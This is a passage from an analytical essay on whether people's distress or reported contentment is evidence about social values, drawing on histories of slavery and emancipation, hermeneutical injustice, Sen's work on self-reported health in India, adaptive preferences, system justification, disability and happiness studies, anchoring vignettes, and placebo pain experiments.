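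Fuerstein traces the dilemma to a disagreement about what people's misery shows about the social order. Liberals hold that everyone's interests count equally and that people have a special claim to judge how their own lives are going. If someone finds the social order deeply hostile to her flourishing, and there is no reason to think she is deluded, liberals take that as a reason to think the order unjustified. A conservative can reject that conclusion in two ways. He can say that those people don't matter, which few now say aloud, or that they have misjudged what they need and should learn to live by the tradition. The senior nurses on the ward would probably take the second view, which doesn't require them to deny that their colleagues are exhausted, or even that exhaustion is bad.

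The distress itself cannot prove the liberal premise, because the conservative already accepts that people are distressed. He rejects the sufferers' standing to say what their distress shows. Other arguments may persuade him. Misak argues that he is throwing away evidence, and traditions that tell people to adapt have often turned out to be mistaken about what those people could do. The first argument relies on a norm of belief and the second on the historical record, so both draw on something beyond the distress.

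Argument alone, then, fully supports only one of the three kinds of independence, independence of occurrence. Neither Sellars nor Eames shows that a feeling can occur only if it fits the prevailing values, although whether a particular feeling arose independently is a question about its causes. Independence of content holds in a weaker form, for distress such as pain or exhaustion that people can trace to a cause without settling what is good. Independence of authority does not hold, because even if pain by itself may give someone a reason to relieve it, it is a reason to change a society's values only for people who also accept that the sufferer's life matters as much as theirs and that her own account of it deserves some trust.

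## Historical cases in which distress changed values or was explained away

If distress has no authority of its own, its effect on a society's values depends on how people interpret it, and the defenders of an arrangement usually have an explanation for it. Elizabeth Anderson has studied the end of slavery partly to find out how such explanations fail. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how we can tell whether a change in norms was an improvement without assuming the answer we prefer. She proposes looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms because they had learned something or corrected a bias, we have some reason to think the new norms are better.

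### Slavery and the contented slave

Slaveholders denied that enslaved people suffered much, and seldom argued that their suffering was unimportant. In the British debate, according to *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020), they answered their critics by describing the people they owned as a contented peasantry. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes the "endless volumes" in which American slaveholders claimed that slaves were happier than Northern "wage slaves", because an owner would not turn his workers out when the price of cotton fell.

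The people making this claim about what enslaved people felt also controlled what enslaved people could safely say. An owner who asked a slave whether he was content would probably have heard that he was. Anderson therefore relies on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's report. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no comparable stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. The lack of movement south matters more, because nothing stopped a Northern mill hand from moving to what was supposedly the better position. Most enslaved people never escaped, but patrols and dogs helped keep them there, so their staying doesn't show that they were content.

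Samuel Cartwright, a physician in New Orleans, attributed slaves' escapes to a mental disease in his *Report on the Diseases and Physical Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851). He called it *drapetomania*, from the Greek words for a runaway and for madness. He believed that black people were naturally submissive and that a healthy slave would stay. He blamed the disease on masters who treated slaves as equals and on masters who treated them cruelly. He advised masters to feed and house slaves well, keep them in the position of children, and whip any who became sulky without cause. He also described a second disease, *dysaesthesia aethiopica*, which supposedly made slaves careless and destructive at work. He said overseers called it "rascality". Anderson counts the same kinds of behavior, including walking off the plantation without a pass and breaking tools, among the ways slaves refused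 the regime.

Under Cartwright's description, escapes counted in favor of slavery, because more runaways meant that owners needed firmer control. A medical explanation of the wish to flee can be legitimate, since a patient with a high fever may try to leave a hospital that is helping her. But Cartwright defined health to include submission, so no escape could count as a reasonable response to being a slave.

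The theory did badly where people could check it. Frederick Law Olmsted, in *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* (1856), observed that white indentured servants had run away too, and joked that the disease must have come from Europe. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838, wrote in *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855) that a slave with a bad master wants a good one, while a slave with a good master wants to be his own master. If he was right, owners who took Cartwright's advice about food and housing might have had more runaways. His remark also makes it harder to weigh values by how much distress they cause, because on his account people objected to slavery itself most clearly when they were suffering least from hunger and blows.

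Southern politicians also claimed that abolitionist pamphlets were stirring up people who would otherwise have been content. In this report's terms, they were alleging a manufactured signal. But slaves periodically attacked slavery in many earlier civilisations, none of which had a lasting abolitionist movement, according to the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' notes to a podcast interview.

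Anderson needs a moral premise to conclude from these facts that slavery is wrong, and she explicitly adopts the view that morality consists of principles people can will together. She says one or two objectors would prove little, but hundreds of thousands of people organising against slavery are strong evidence that people can't will it together. This makes the scale of resistance relevant if enslaved people's agreement counts, though Cartwright had assumed it didn't.

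### What emancipation tested

Even people who accepted that premise could discount the distress. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet held that slavery violated the rights of slaves, but he proposed to end it so slowly that most people born into it in his day would have remained slaves for decades. He feared that a sudden end would ruin the owners and the economy. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately because their rights were being violated. Anderson sees bias in the difference. Condorcet may also have thought the practical obstacles were different, since the Latin American governments that adopted gradual emancipation did so partly to get slave owners to cooperate, though the people who had to wait had no say.

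Much of the fear of emancipation came from a prediction that people would not work beyond subsistence unless someone forced them to. In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein recounts Anderson's history of the British case, in which economic incentives alone proved enough to make people productive after emancipation. Industrialisation also made prosperity depend less on the kind of field labor slaves had done. Fuerstein notes that slavery could be economically inferior without being morally inferior. But the prediction had rested largely on the belief that black people were naturally lazy and cared for little beyond subsistence. That belief also made it easier to dismiss black people's complaints, so there was one less reason to ignore them when it lost support.

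The economic record is less favorable than this account suggests. History in Focus, a British history website, reports that abolition in the Caribbean seemed to have produced "nothing but disappointment all round". Earlier historians blamed the planters for clinging to wasteful methods, but historians since the 1970s have largely rejected that picture. Anderson's case would be weaker if it depended on plantation output.

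Output was probably the wrong thing to measure, though. During the American Civil War, Northern missionaries and teachers oversaw a community of former slaves at Port Royal in South Carolina. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Port Royal Experiment*, they and the federal government would judge the experiment by whether free labor could match the cotton yields of slavery. Planters measured success that way, but freed people had other measures. Macmillan's *The Quest for Land*, part of a history textbook, describes former slaves across the South vowing to accept no gang work, no overseers, no whippings and no regulation of their private lives. Within months of the war's end, according to Macmillan's *White Landlords, Black Sharecroppers*, perhaps a third of black women had left the fields to work in their own homes. If cotton output were the only measure, their departure would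 have counted as evidence against freedom.

The most important part of Anderson's account is therefore who took part in interpreting the results. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of work changed what others understood freedom to mean and partly corrected racist ideas about them. She concludes that in every case they gained more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on moral argument alone. In the American South, for instance, they preferred renting land to working for wages, and sharecropping emerged as a compromise with the landlords.

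Governments tried to limit this contest. The British Emancipation Act banned former slaves from striking or slowing their work, though EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* adds that most such protests were illegal in Britain as well. In the United States, Searchable Museum's *Visions of Freedom* describes the Black Codes, under which some Southern states made freed people sign labor contracts on terms close to slavery, and vagrancy laws that made unemployment a crime. Under laws like these, workers still objected to the terms, but it became dangerous to show it.

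The planters, meanwhile, had predicted that black people would not work without coercion, and Macmillan reports that they went on believing it after the prediction failed. Only people who were less committed to that belief could learn from emancipation.

### Distress without a name

Unlike enslaved people, who had no difficulty saying what was wrong, some people feel that something is wrong but have no good way to describe it. Miranda Fricker discusses two such cases in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where she introduces the term *hermeneutical injustice*. Someone suffers it when her society lacks the concepts she needs to make sense of an important part of her experience, because people like her have had too little part in forming its shared concepts. Fricker takes both cases from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the American women's movement.

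Carmita Wood worked in a laboratory at Cornell University, where an eminent scientist repeatedly brushed against her breasts and, after a Christmas party, kissed her in an elevator against her will. She started using the stairs. She developed pains in her neck and back, and her right thumb went numb. When the university did not give her a transfer, she resigned and applied for unemployment insurance. The form asked why she had left, but she was ashamed and could not find a way to describe what had happened, so she wrote that her reasons were personal. The office rejected her claim. Most people at the time would have called the scientist's behavior flirting, and might have thought that a woman who minded it lacked a sense of humor. In 1975 Wood told her story to a group of women at Cornell, and they found that each of them had a similar one. They considered several names for what had happened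 to them and chose *sexual harassment*.

In the second case, Wendy Sanford became depressed after the birth of her son. She and her husband both blamed her. At a women's meeting she heard others talk about postnatal depression, and in less than an hour she decided that she was not deficient. Her depression was partly physiological and partly caused by the isolation in which new mothers lived.

Comparing experiences helped both women explain their distress, and doing so required little moral theory. One woman's misery at work may well come from her temperament, but if many women with different temperaments have become miserable in similar circumstances, the circumstances are the likelier cause. Sanford mainly learned a cause of her distress, while Wood's group also made a judgment, because calling something harassment implies that nobody should have to put up with it.

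Wood always had some understanding of what was happening. She took the stairs, so she knew whom she was avoiding and roughly why. But she lacked a description that a claims office would accept as a reason for leaving a job, and not having one affected her report at least as much as her own understanding. Fricker points out that the scientist lacked the concept too, but this did him no harm and probably suited him.

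Philosophers often say that people in Wood's position have *situated knowledge*, meaning that they know things about their circumstances, including moral things, that others don't. In *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, Haslanger (2023) suggests an alternative, that what people can value depends on the practices available to them, and that a group may construct a value rather than discover one everybody had overlooked. On this view, the women at Cornell were partly working out what colleagues owe one another. This seems to explain better how they arrived at the name, but it means that their distress did not show that the old norms had failed by a standard both sides already shared. Haslanger replies that a critic can often appeal to vague ultimate values that people share, such as well-being. She admits that such appeals may fail with people who hold different ultimate values or who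 benefit greatly from the way things are.

A new name for distress isn't always an advance, as *drapetomania* shows. The women at Cornell were describing their own experience, and any of them could have said the description didn't fit, but nobody asked the runaways whether Cartwright's description fit them. This gives us more reason to trust the women's account, though people who suffer together can also agree on a mistaken explanation.

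### Support that came after the change

Some people feel no distress about a practice until others have begun to end it. The slave trader John Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about his work. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had seriously begun to challenge the trade. Fuerstein thinks whole societies often change in this order.

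One of Fuerstein's examples is school segregation in the United States. Black children suffered under it, while its defenders said that separation suited both races. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1954 in *Brown v. Board of Education*, but the massive opposition to the decision took years to weaken. Another example is same-sex marriage. Psychiatrists once attributed the unhappiness of gay people to homosexuality itself, which the American Psychiatric Association listed as a mental disorder until 1973. Fuerstein says same-sex marriage won broad support only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures.

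Fuerstein explains the delay by arguing that people's emotional responses to one another depend on the relationships they have had, which unjust practices restrict. A white parent in a segregated town would have had few chances to know black families as neighbors or friends, so segregation had helped to form his feelings about integration. Arguing with the parent, or asking him to imagine a different town, would leave those feelings largely unchanged. Fuerstein cites psychological research that associates friendships across groups with less anxiety and prejudice, and integrated schools with less implicit bias. He concludes that people may have to change a practice before they can judge it well.

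In the marriage case, he stresses that gay couples had become open about who they were. Someone who had worked beside a gay colleague for years without knowing it had learned nothing about gay people from the experience.

The timing in this case is less clear than Fuerstein suggests. Gallup polls found that 27 percent of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996. Massachusetts became the first state to allow such marriages in 2004. Support grew after that and had reached 60 percent by May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country. Contact with openly gay relatives and colleagues could have changed people's feelings without any change in the law, so we can't conclude from the timing that legal reform caused the rise in support.

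Many opponents of these reforms were also distressed, and Fuerstein asks whether it proves anything that such opposition faded. He imagines a movement for even worse segregation, which people might also come to approve of if institutions shape moral feeling. He replies that in a democracy some of the people hurt by a bad change will recognise the injury, describe it and organise against it, whereas a good change tends to help people understand one another better and so weakens unwarranted objections. He concedes that he has no perfectly general argument linking moral progress to better understanding, and that changes of belief may take several generations. In that case, public opposition may disappear because opponents die and their grandchildren approve of the reform, without anyone's distress having faded.

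It is more useful to ask what the distress was about. Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted dire consequences, and Fuerstein cites a brief by the American Psychological Association as evidence that these have not followed. Insofar as people feared those consequences, their fear was a poor signal. Others may have been right about what they stood to lose. Haslanger describes mothers who were skilled at raising boys and girls to fit their expected roles and took delight in it. As those roles loosen, the skill becomes less useful, and a mother may lose part of her sense of who she is. If her distress fades, she has adapted to a real loss. That loss may not justify keeping the old roles, but the fact that she adapted doesn't settle whether it does.

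Distress is more informative when it persists. Slaveholders had generations to make enslaved people accept slavery, and the power to punish those who did not, yet enslaved people still resisted. Their resistance is good evidence that their objection was more than discomfort with something unfamiliar. We can't safely infer from a lack of objection that conditions are acceptable, because people in poor conditions can form adaptive preferences and stop objecting.

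### The limits of historical cases

Anderson and Fuerstein chose their cases knowing how they ended, and most of their readers approve of the endings. A fair test of their accounts would include movements whose results we deplore. After the Civil War, many white Southerners regarded black citizenship as an intolerable humiliation. They organised in large numbers, disrupted the existing order, and built a system of segregation that lasted well into the twentieth century. Anderson could answer that they did this by silencing the people most affected, so the process does not count as a way of learning. That is a good answer, but, like Kitcher's method, it starts from the requirement that everyone affected have a voice.

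Distress was also not enough to bring about abolition. Among societies whose slaves resisted, only eighteenth-century Britain produced a lasting movement against slavery. Brown, a historian of abolition, explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances for the British campaign. Without that campaign, enslaved people would have suffered just as much, but philosophers would have had no successful campaign to study. Organised protest by the sufferers isn't always necessary for change, since children and animals have gained legal protection without any movement of their own.

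The surviving records are also biased, because slaveholders could publish their views at length while several Southern states made it illegal to teach slaves to write. Even sympathetic records can mislead. In *Black Laborers, the Republican Party, and the Crisis of Reconstruction*, Kelly studies strikes in the South Carolina rice fields in 1876. He criticises recent histories for relying almost entirely on opinion published in the North, and uses archives to show that freed people were also in conflict with Republican officials in the South, who were supposed to be their allies. Owners' newspaper advertisements for runaway slaves are good evidence against the claim that slaves were content, because the owners had no wish to help slavery's opponents.

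Fricker's cases have a different weakness. Brownmiller was an activist in the movement she describes, and she published her memoir in 1999, more than twenty years after the meetings at Cornell. By then everyone involved had long known the term *sexual harassment*, and would have found it hard to recall how the distress felt before they knew it.

Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, objects to the whole approach. She argues that philosophers tend to read moral history as a series of problems that our ancestors solved by applying liberal values, which neglects conflicts among those values. People who act on one value often have to sacrifice another, and their solution then causes unexpected problems. She cites Kwame Anthony Appiah's work on honor, a value that helped end foot-binding in China but is also used to justify killing women in Pakistan.

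Emancipation offers an example of the conflict she means. *The Quest for Land* describes a freedman whose idea of freedom included a husband's ownership of his wife's labor. Some women who left the fields may have escaped the planter's control only to come under a husband's, while others became heads of their own households. A wife's distress at the new arrangement would have shown that her family's independence conflicted with her own, not that emancipation was a mistake or that families were wrong to want independence from planters. She would still have had to decide which mattered more.

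## Surveys in which people in poor conditions report contentment

Historians have to infer how enslaved people felt from escapes and runaway notices. Researchers can ask living people how they feel, but people in bad conditions often say they are doing well.

In 1944, the year after a famine killed at least two million people in Bengal, doctors surveyed villagers at Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that 48.5 percent of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows.

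The widows are unlikely to have been that much healthier. Some may have been younger than the widowers, since *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* (Jensen) reports that Indian wives are on average six years younger than their husbands. But evidence suggests that Indian women as a group were worse off than men. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. He linked such gaps to families giving women less food and medical care.

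Nearly all of the difference at Singur came from the answer "indifferent", which 45.6 percent of the widowers and none of the widows gave. Similar shares of the two groups, 2.9 percent of the widowers and 2.5 percent of the widows, called themselves ill. The groups therefore differed mainly in their use of a vague word, and not in how often they reported definite illness, for which there are fairly clear standards. Perhaps the widows did not feel unwell, or felt unwell but thought it normal for a widow, or took "indifferent" to mean something worse than the men did.

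### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

Sen (2002) found a similar pattern among Indian states in the editorial *Health*. Kerala, where nearly all young people could read and life expectancy was about 74 years, had by far the highest rate of reported illness in India. Bihar, which had poor schools and clinics and lower life expectancy, had one of the lowest. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Ranking the three places by these reports would make Bihar the healthiest and the United States the least healthy.

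People in Kerala have continued to report more illness than people in India as a whole. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, 112 of every 1,000 people in Kerala reported an illness in 1995 and 294 did in 2018, compared with 56 and 79 in India as a whole.

Sen's explanation was that people learn to recognise illness from schools and doctors. Someone who has never met a doctor able to treat breathlessness may think it is part of growing old. This can happen in rich countries too. *The medicalisation of old age* (Ebrahim, 2002) recounts how the British doctor Marjory Warren showed in the 1930s that many old people in workhouse wards had treatable diseases and could recover enough to leave. Others had seen their condition as a social problem.

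Kerala's high figures may have other causes. People who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases, though Sen said that the gap remained when he compared people of the same age. Survey methods also affect the figures. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, point out that one member of a household may answer for the others, so a low figure can reflect what a husband or parent has noticed. They add that the earliest national surveys counted people as ill if they had been in bed for at least a day or unable to carry on as usual, whereas later ones counted anyone who felt ill. The older definition depends less on what a respondent considers normal.

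Using national surveys, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found that poor and uneducated Indians report more illness than better-off Indians. They would report less if deprivation always made people overlook illness. The odds of reporting some illness were about one and a half times as high for people with no education as for the most educated. The paper concludes that researchers have been too dismissive of what people say about their health. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar result in a survey in 2014, although they also cite a study of Kerala in which the highest-spending households were 41 percent more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending ones.

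These results rule out the simplest version of Sen's claim, but they don't show that poor people report all their illnesses. Suppose that 40 in 100 uneducated villagers are ill and half of them say so, while 10 in 100 graduates are ill and all of them say so. The villagers would report twice as much illness as the graduates but have four times as much. A survey would correctly show more illness among the villagers but miss half of it.

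To find out how much illness people miss, researchers need a measurement that doesn't depend on their answers. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's answers with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the answers substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. Hypertension usually causes no symptoms until it has done damage, so many of these people had no feeling to suppress or misdescribe. A test of values that begins with felt breakdown would miss their condition. Headaches and nausea are different because, as Sen observed, feeling ill is part of being ill, and a doctor can't overrule the patient about that feeling.

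### Sour grapes

Sen thought that deprived people also come to want less. They may be resigned to their position, and a person with no hope of change can avoid disappointment by wanting only what seems possible and learning to enjoy what Sen called "small mercies". He noted that a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare might answer by describing how her family was doing.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster described a mechanism for this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and the tension can ease if the thing comes to seem less desirable. Elster stressed that this happens without the person's knowledge. She doesn't choose to want less, and she would probably deny that her lack of options had affected what she wants.

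A Stoic who trains herself to want only what she can have also ends up with desires that fit her circumstances, but she knows what she is doing and has reasons for it. Elster called this *character planning*. He suggested that it tends to make people value what they have more highly, while the fox's mechanism tends to make them think less of what they can't have. He also distinguished the fox's mechanism from learning. A woman who has lived in a city and returned to her village because she liked it better will probably still prefer the village if offered a flat in the city, but one who prefers it only because she could never leave may change her mind when she gets the chance.

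All of these women might tell an interviewer that they were satisfied with village life, but that answer would not show how they had come to be satisfied. Elster raised this objection against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a society could score well by giving people so little that they stopped wanting more.

Strictly speaking, the fox changes a belief, not a preference. He likes sweet grapes as much as ever, but has persuaded himself that these aren't sweet. A nurse might likewise keep wanting shorter shifts but come to believe that no hospital could afford them, or she might stop wanting them. Evidence about hospital budgets could change her belief, but it would not by itself restore a lost desire.

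### Believing that the system is fair

People can also become content with a social order by coming to think it is fair. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are motivated to see the system they live under as legitimate, sometimes against their own interests, which psychologists call *system justification*. Jost and others later argued that such beliefs work as a palliative, because a person who thinks she has got what she deserves has less to be angry about.

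The best-known evidence comes from *Why Are Conservatives Happier Than Liberals?* (2008), by Jaime Napier and John Jost. In surveys from the United States and nine other countries, conservatives reported being somewhat happier or more satisfied than liberals, even after Napier and Jost adjusted for differences such as income and religious attendance. Much of the remaining gap disappeared when they also adjusted for how far people thought inequality was justified. In American surveys from 1974 to 2004, the gap widened as incomes became more unequal, which would make sense if inequality bothers liberals more.

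These surveys are indirect evidence about poor people, since most of the conservatives in them were not poor. Rankin, Jost and Wakslak (2009) studied Americans with low incomes. White respondents who justified the system more reported more satisfaction and a greater sense of security, but the same pattern did not appear among black respondents. Vargas-Salfate and colleagues (2018) surveyed 5,901 people in 18 countries twice. People who justified the system more tended to report better well-being, and this held across social classes. Surveying the same people twice helps address the possibility that being happy makes people think better of their country, but it can't rule out a third cause, such as an easygoing temperament.

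Jost and colleagues argued in 2003 that disadvantaged people justify the social system more than advantaged people do, because they have more discomfort to explain away. Mark Brandt (2013) tested this with American and international surveys covering 151,794 people. On average, the relationship was close to zero or reversed, with disadvantaged people somewhat less likely to see the system as legitimate. Believing that the system is fair may comfort the poor people who believe it, but the surveys give no reason to assume that poor people in general believe it.

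The conservatives in these studies also may not have felt happier. Wojcik and colleagues (2015) found that the difference in reported happiness was largely due to conservatives' stronger tendency to describe themselves in flattering terms. When the researchers looked at behavior instead, such as the words politicians used and how genuinely people smiled in photographs, liberals appeared slightly happier. This shows how much a gap in reported satisfaction can depend on how people present themselves. It doesn't show that liberals are happier, because a smile in an official portrait is a poor measure of how someone's life is going.

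### Contentment that outsiders refuse to believe

Researchers can believe reports of contentment too easily, but disabled people have long had the opposite problem of not being believed. Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency staff in American hospitals to imagine surviving a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 percent of people who had survived such injuries said they were. The staff were predicting how they would feel about a life they had never lived, and some of them would have to make urgent decisions about patients who had just been injured this way.

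One explanation for this is *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency of people's feelings to move back toward their earlier level after their circumstances change. The study most often cited for it, by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. They asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The average was 2.96, which is higher than most readers would guess but lower than the control group's 3.82. The researchers also had not measured the injured people's happiness before their accidents.

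Studies that follow the same people over time avoid that last difficulty. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British household surveys to track people before and after they became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and on average hardly recovered. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), also using British data, estimated that people recovered about a third to a half of the loss. So becoming disabled seems to make many people less satisfied, though by much less than the hospital staff imagined.

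People may also overstate their happiness when asked general questions about life satisfaction. Riis and colleagues (2005) tried to measure feelings more directly. For a week, handheld computers prompted 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent hours each week on dialysis, and 49 healthy people to record their mood at random moments. The two groups' moods were about the same, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be far more miserable than the patients reported being. A patient could still have reported a better mood out of pride, but keeping this up many times a day for a week would have been tiring.

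In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing such reports as adaptive preferences. She points out that people who do so usually start by assuming that disability makes a life worse. They then treat a disabled person's satisfaction as a sign that she has adapted to something bad, so nothing she could say would count against the assumption. Cartwright reasoned the same way about runaway slaves, except that he explained away misery rather than contentment.

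Barnes's objection applies only to some doubts about reports of contentment. Sen had mortality figures as evidence against what people in Bihar said. If a deaf woman says she has a good life, and she is healthy, likes her work and is close to her friends, someone who doubts her has no comparable evidence and can only point again to her deafness.

### When to discount a contented answer

Serene Khader, who writes about the ethics of development, has proposed a test for such cases. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues against asking whether a preference is autonomous, because deprived people often choose quite rationally among bad options. A mother who eats last so that her children can have enough may know exactly what she is giving up. Khader calls a preference *inappropriately adaptive* only if it meets three conditions:

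1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. She would probably change it if she had better conditions and a chance to think it over.

Khader's test is about preferences, but it can be adapted to reports. Suppose a widow at Singur said her health was fine and she didn't need a doctor. If she was anemic, refusing a doctor would have been bad for her health, and she would have formed that view in a village that had just been through a famine. Somebody could check whether she would have kept that view after a few months of good food and treatment.

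The deaf woman's contentment does not meet the test's first condition, because a person can be deaf and flourish. Better conditions probably would not change her mind either. If her town provided more interpreters, she would probably say that her life had improved, but that would not mean she had been wrong to call it good before. To dismiss her report, a researcher would have to show that her satisfaction depended on poor treatment, not merely that she would accept better treatment.

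Larocque, Mohindra and colleagues (2007) raised a harder case in *Is the “good” self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading?* The Paniya are among the lowest social groups in India and live in Kerala, where people generally report more illness than in any other state, yet they reported good health. Their poverty is a reason to look further, but discounting their reports would require evidence that they were in fact ill.

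Khader's first condition needs an account of basic flourishing, so her test is still circular. She wants people from different cultures to work out that account together and keep it minimal enough that most traditions would accept it. Few people dispute that anemia is bad for people, but there would be much more disagreement about whether a woman can flourish while obeying her husband. An outsider who discounted a wife's contentment because she obeys her husband would mostly be relying on the outsider's own values.

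The third condition is also hard to apply in practice, because people who move to better circumstances acquire new habits and neighbors, and a change of mind may show that they have adapted again. Khader therefore advises development workers to talk with the people whose preferences they doubt before trying to change anything. This advice fits Kitcher's proposal for reviews that don't wait for complaints, since a reviewer who assumed from the start that everyone was deluded would have no reason to ask for their views.

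### Feeling, description and answer scale

When someone in poor conditions reports contentment, any of the last three links in the signal chain may be responsible. She may no longer mind her condition, or she may still feel bad but put it down to age or fate. Or she may feel and describe her condition as others would, but use the answer scale differently, choosing "good" for some states that others would call "fair". A developer who trains an AI model on satisfaction ratings faces the same uncertainty.

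Gary King and colleagues (2004) developed *anchoring vignettes*, a way to detect differences in how people use a scale. An interviewer asks respondents to rate themselves and also the imaginary people in short descriptions, using the same scale. Since everyone hears the same descriptions, differences in how they rate the imaginary people should come from the way they use the scale.

A widow and a widower might rate their health from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They might also rate the health of two imaginary villagers. Mira gets out of breath on steep paths but does all her usual work. Lata has pain most nights and can't carry water.

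| | Own health | Mira (mild trouble) | Lata (serious trouble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Widower | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The widow rates her own health one point higher than the widower rates his. But she gives herself the same score as Lata, and he gives himself the same score as Mira. To compare them, a researcher replaces each person's score with its position relative to the scores that person gave the vignettes. With two vignettes there are five positions: below Lata (1), level with Lata (2), between Lata and Mira (3), level with Mira (4) and above Mira (5). The widow is at 2 and the widower at 4, so he now ranks as healthier. Her self-rating of 4 is roughly equivalent to a rating of 1 from him.

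King and his colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently voted a governing party out of office. Yet more than 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of an imaginary person who suffers in silence.

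For health, the corrections have been smaller. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2008), in *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?*, used vignettes in Indonesia, India and China and found that social groups used the scales differently, but that this did not greatly distort the measured health gaps between them. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, instead compared people's ratings with more objective signs of illness and disability, and concluded that older women's perceptions of their health depend on the region they live in.

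Vignettes work only if people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the imaginary villagers, and if everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. The widow might not meet the first condition. If she thinks a widow should not complain, she may call Lata's health bad and her own identical health good. Her ratings could then be 4 for herself, 4 for Mira and 2 for Lata, and the researcher would conclude that she had only mild trouble.

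A widow who really had only mild trouble would give those same ratings, and so would one who had been in pain for so long that she hardly noticed it. Vignettes can't distinguish these women, because the differences between them arise before any of them chooses a number. A medical examination could identify the healthy one, but it wouldn't show whether the other two still felt pain, since people with similar injuries can feel very different amounts of it.

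Researchers can get better evidence of the feeling itself in several ways. They can ask her at random moments how she feels, the method Riis and colleagues used. They can also ask specific questions, such as how many times pain woke her last night, which leave less room for her views on what widows should expect. Or they can treat her and then ask how she was before. If she says she had been in pain all along without realising it, that is some evidence that her description had changed while the feeling remained. But she may be judging the past by her new standard, or misremembering it, and researchers can't go back to check. Experimenters can at least change how people describe a situation while holding the situation fixed, and see whether the feeling changes too.

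## Experiments that change how people feel or judge a problem

Pain suits these experiments because an experimenter can apply the same heat to the same person twice and change only one thing in between.

### Relief from a cream that does nothing

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, and many people who take one for pain say they hurt less. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) ran the largest brain-imaging experiment on this effect, with 392 people, and reported it in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*. They put the same inert cream on two patches of each person's skin, calling it "Prodicaine", an effective painkiller, on one patch and a control cream with no effects on the other. Before the test, they secretly applied less heat to the Prodicaine patch so that the drug seemed to work. Then they scanned each person's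 brain while heating both patches to the same temperatures, between 46.5 and 47.5°C.

People rated the pain on a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.061 meant "weak" and 0.172 meant "moderate". The average was 0.183 on the control patch and 0.129 on the Prodicaine patch. Raising the temperature by one degree added 0.062 to the average rating, so the name on the cream reduced reported pain almost as much as lowering the temperature by one degree would. Psychologists usually express such differences relative to how much scores vary, and call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. By that measure, the effect on reported pain was 0.53.

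But believing in the cream barely changed the *neurologic pain signature*, a pattern of brain activity that strengthens as a painful stimulus gets stronger. Researchers score a brain image for this pattern by multiplying the activity at each point by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Belief changed the score by only 0.04, and the data favored no effect by odds of 23 to 1. The cream also reduced reported pain from pressure by 0.34, although the researchers had not rigged a demonstration with pressure beforehand. The signature again hardly changed.

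Other laboratories have found similar results. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) combined data from 603 healthy people in 20 experiments. Painful stimulation raised the signature by 2.30, a very large effect. Placebos lowered reported pain by 0.66 but the signature by only 0.08. Even among the people who reported the most relief, the signature fell by only 0.22.

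The signature covers only about a tenth of the brain, so a larger team examined the rest using data from the same 603 people. Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, found small reductions in many areas, none larger than 0.2. Some were in a part of the thalamus that receives pain signals from the body, and people who reported more relief tended to show larger reductions. Placebos therefore seem to affect the circuits that process painful input, but too weakly to explain how much relief people report.

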